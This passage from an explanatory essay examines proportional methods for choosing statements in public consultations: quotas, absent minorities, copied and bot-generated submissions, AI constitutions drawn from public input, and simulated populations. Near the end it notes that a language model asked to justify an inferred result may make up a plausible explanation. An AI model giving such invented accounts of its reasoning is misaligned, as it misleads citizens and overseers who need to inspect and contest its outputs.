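A group can be large enough and still have no claim because its members do not all want the same thing. Suppose 600 disabled passengers take part in a consultation about railway stations, again with a quota of 500:

| Passengers | Step-free entrances | Audible announcements | More seats |
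|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total approvals | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Any two of these passengers share at least one demand, but no demand has 500 supporters, so a slate can leave out all three demands and still satisfy JR. The stronger rules for large groups don't help either, because 600 people make up only one full quota, which entitles them only to a statement that at least 500 of them approve.

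All 600 could support a general statement, such as "Stations should be accessible to disabled people". If a participant or a language model writes it, the group has a claim to representation. But officials who read it won't learn whether to build ramps or install seats.

### People who did not take part

The quota is a share of the participants, not of the population. Suppose 5,000 of a town's 50,000 residents respond to a consultation, so the quota for a slate of ten statements is 500 people. A language minority makes up 15% of the town, or 7,500 people, but only 5% of them, or 375, respond. That is too few to guarantee a place on the slate, although the minority would fill one and a half quotas if every resident counted.

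Organisers can correct for this by weighting the responses so that each of the 375 counts for 20 residents and each of the other 4,625 participants for about nine. Weighting restores the minority's claim if its members agree, but it requires personal data and assumes that those who responded think like those who did not. It also gives more influence to anyone who misrepresents a neglected group.

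Inviting a random sample avoids relying on volunteers, but most people decline. Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8 to 13% accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, in which a cross-section of the public discusses an issue and makes recommendations. They suggest that AI tools could admit many more people and help those who struggle with the language or with writing. That may make taking part easier, but it doesn't reach people who never hear about the consultation or who distrust its organisers. Bachmann and colleagues accept that formal methods can help evaluate efforts to include marginalised groups but cannot replace those efforts.

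### Copied submissions

A group that did not exist before the consultation can also claim a place. If somebody adds 600 copies of one text to 5,000 genuine responses, the total is 5,600 and the quota for ten places is 560. The copies exceed the quota and are identical, so any core factor guarantees them a place.

Under rules that give large groups several places, more copies can buy more places. With n genuine responses, x copies fill j quotas if x is at least j(n + x)/k, which means

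x ≥ jn/(k − j).

With 5,000 genuine responses and ten places, 556 copies are enough for one place and 5,000 are enough for five. JR and the core guarantee the copies only one place, but the copies still raise the quota for everyone else. A group of 530 genuine responses that had a claim when the quota was 500 loses it if the quota rises to 560.

Mass submissions have already distorted consultations. In 2023, a UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping received 118,756 responses. The health department identified 90,835 of them as fraudulent, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the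 department had counted every response. Among the responses it considered genuine, 79.6% supported them.

These bots only ticked boxes, so they would not have affected a slate made from written answers. The department noticed answers that the online form could not have produced, and many duplicates from a few internet addresses. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who wrote the study, could not check the classification because the department withheld the necessary data, and they could not establish who sent the responses. A language model could now give each fake response its own wording, which would make such a campaign harder to detect.

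Some mass submissions are genuine. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. With ten places, the quota would have been 66,844, so the other 2,444 respondents could not have claimed a place even if they had all agreed. Merging identical campaign texts would have solved that problem, but any real people who signed the same text would then have counted as one person.

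More than 20,000 comments against proposed air-quality rules in California came through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered campaign platform, according to Los Angeles Times reporting carried by Government Technology. The regulator dropped the proposal. It is unclear how many of the supposed senders knew about their messages. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reports that when the regulator's staff contacted a sample of them, at least three said they had not written. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that CiviClick's founder denies this campaign used AI. Whether or not AI was used, a method that counts texts would treat each message as a participant.

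Organisers have several defences, but each has a cost:

| Defence | What it can stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merge identical texts | Exact copies, but not reworded ones | Real people who sign a shared letter count as one |
| Add puzzles for humans (CAPTCHAs) or limit responses per internet address | Simple bots | People with disabilities or shared connections may be unable to respond |
| Contact a sample of senders | Names used without consent, if enough senders reply | Takes staff time and leaves most responses unchecked |
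| Verify everyone's identity | Most invented participants | Deters people who lack documents or need anonymity |
| Accept only a random sample | Uninvited submissions | Excludes volunteers, and most people invited decline |

Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos notes that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. The barriers may exclude some of the minorities that a proportional method is meant to protect. If organisers can verify participants, a reasonable compromise is to count every person who signs a campaign letter but treat the letter as only one candidate statement. Six hundred real supporters then keep their claim to a place among the selected statements but cannot fill several places with the same text.

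### Which population should steer an AI system?

The question of whom to count also arises when developers use public input to decide how an AI system should behave. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) presents a method for writing a constitution, a list of principles on which developers train a language model. The method draws on what some people wrote directly about the principles AI should follow, and on what others, called annotators, wrote when they compared two answers to a prompt and explained which they preferred.

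For the first kind, Bell and colleagues split each person's text into separate principles, embedded them and grouped them using the proportionally fair clustering of Chen and colleagues. They set the number of clusters so that each would represent at least three principles. Because this quota is based on principles instead of people, someone who wrote a long list had more influence than someone who wrote a single sentence.

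They advise against proportional clustering for the annotators' explanations. Annotators respond to the prompts they receive, which may never touch on their most serious concerns. If most prompts ask for factual help, most explanations will be about clear and accurate answers, and a proportional method would reproduce the mix of prompts instead of the annotators' values. A keyword count supports this argument. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the statements people wrote about AI in general but in 0.7% of the annotators' explanations. For safety, the figures were 10.7% and 2.5%. The two datasets came from different people, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

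The final constitution has no proportional guarantee even for the first group. After clustering, the method ranks the clusters by how close together their principles are and keeps the five tightest, so a few people who use nearly the same words can displace a larger group whose wording varies. The other five principles come from the annotators.

In a survey, 40 of 51 people preferred this constitution for governing AI in the United States to one based only on annotators' choices. This shows that the constitution has broad appeal, but not whether it represents minorities. Bell and colleagues call the constitution a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify, because the method scores principles those people have never seen.

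### Can simulated people represent real ones?

In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), in which a chatbot asked a moral or political question consults simulated members of a suitable population and summarises their answers. SAGE does not fix the population. The chatbot would show whom it consulted, and the user could choose a different population. This choice can determine whether a minority is represented at all, since a group that makes up 4% of a country may make up 40% of one region.

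Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a fairly small sample can approximately represent a very large population. For a population of N people and k selected answers, the sample needs about

ln(2kN/δ)/(2ε²)

people, where δ is the risk of failure and ε is a margin added to the size a group needs. For eight billion people, ten answers, a 5% risk and a margin of three percentage points, the formula gives about 16,000. Kraiczy and colleagues put the number at roughly 9,000, but that corresponds to a margin of four points.

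With a margin of three percentage points, a group needs 13% of the population instead of 10% to be guaranteed a place. The guarantee is also looser than it would be if everybody were in the sample. If some answer lies within an angle θ of every group member's views, at least one member is guaranteed a selected answer within 4θ of their own views. If θ is 20 degrees (a similarity of 0.94), that answer could be as far as 80 degrees away (a similarity of 0.17). The theorem guarantees nothing when θ is 45 degrees or more.

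The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every person's views on a question and every possible answer are points on the same sphere, and people value an answer according to its cosine similarity to their views.
- For every person, some possible answer matches their views exactly.
- The sample is a uniformly random selection from the whole population, and the method has the exact answer of everyone in it.

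The 5% risk also applies to each question separately, so a system that answers thousands of questions could fail on many of them.

Real simulations don't give exact answers, so Kraiczy and colleagues prove a second result for the people in the sample. Let g be the largest angle between any person's views and their simulation's answer, and let e be the largest error in the predictions the system uses to choose which simulations to run. The guaranteed angle is θ + 2g + 4e. With θ at 20 degrees, g at 15 and e at 10, the guaranteed angle is 90 degrees, which is a similarity of zero.

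The experiments measured prediction errors but could not measure g or test how faithful the simulations were, because the researchers did not know what the real people would have thought of the answers. This matters most for minorities. If a model makes members of a small religious group sound like everybody else, the group's distinct views are lost before the selection begins, and a proportional rule can't recover them. Kraiczy and colleagues leave open how to handle groups that models simulate less accurately than others.

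### Should a slate mirror divisions or seek common ground?

Proportional methods assume that a slate should reflect the population, including its disagreements. Milli and colleagues defend this aim for chatbots, which they want to act as "faithful mirrors of society". On moral questions without an agreed answer, they worry more that a model will steer people towards a conclusion than that it will be wrong. Revel and Pénigaud defend mirroring on democratic grounds, arguing that people have to recognise themselves in a picture of the public before they can accept decisions based on it.

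Advocates of common ground argue that a list of opposing positions gives officials little to act on and can make a society seem more divided than it is. Bridging rules, which favour statements with support across groups, may reveal agreement that party loyalties hide. Critics reply that a slate of only shared views can conceal a conflict officials need to know about, and that the people it leaves out may reject the result.

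*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to help people accept decisions they oppose. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and their views on pay and hiring. A visual display then showed each interviewee's predicted support alongside recordings of their experiences. In an experiment with 181 people, those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, even though everyone encountered decisions they disagreed with. They also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect.

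This supports showing people the range of views, but it is limited evidence about real politics because the participants were paid online workers and the decisions had no effect on their lives. The display also did not consistently make people more willing to engage with each other, and it sometimes drew attention to divisions. Fulay and colleagues suggest adding features that highlight common ground.

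Revel and Pénigaud want AI summaries to report both areas of agreement and disagreements that cannot be resolved. An organiser could publish a proportional slate and a separate list of the statements with the broadest support, so that the two aims don't compete for the same places. A label could explain how each list was chosen.

### Should inferred opinions bind decisions?

Revel and Pénigaud argue that opinions inferred by AI should inform public debate but never bind a government. Their basic reason is that a public has no single will to measure. In their example, four voters rank three options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a has the most first choices, but if a first place earns two points and a second place one, b wins by nine points to eight. Both methods are defensible, and likewise a different k or a different rule can produce a different slate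 from the same opinions.

Revel and Pénigaud respond to the objection that elections are imperfect too, and that a system that captures people's views in more detail might be more democratic. They argue that voters can see how an election counts them. Each person has one vote and decides how to cast it, while a language model interprets people's words in ways they can't inspect. One could ask the model to justify its result, but it may make up a plausible explanation. Citizens can hold an elected official responsible for a bad decision, but not a model. If people came to believe that the system knew better than they did, they might stop questioning it.

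Bachmann and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that the few people who currently make most of the important decisions about AI systems can ignore advice. They argue that public input should help control these decisions, from whether to build a system to which data and goals to use. They also want safeguards so that developers cannot override the public simply by citing technical reasons. Revel and Pénigaud themselves warn of another risk when advice is not binding, which is that politicians might use AI summaries to justify what they had already decided.

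Revel and Pénigaud object to making inferred opinions binding, but they don't object to binding votes, so the two positions are closer than they seem. A slate could set the agenda, and the people affected could then amend it and vote on what to do. Groups below the quota would also get another chance to be heard if they could add proposals missing from the slate.
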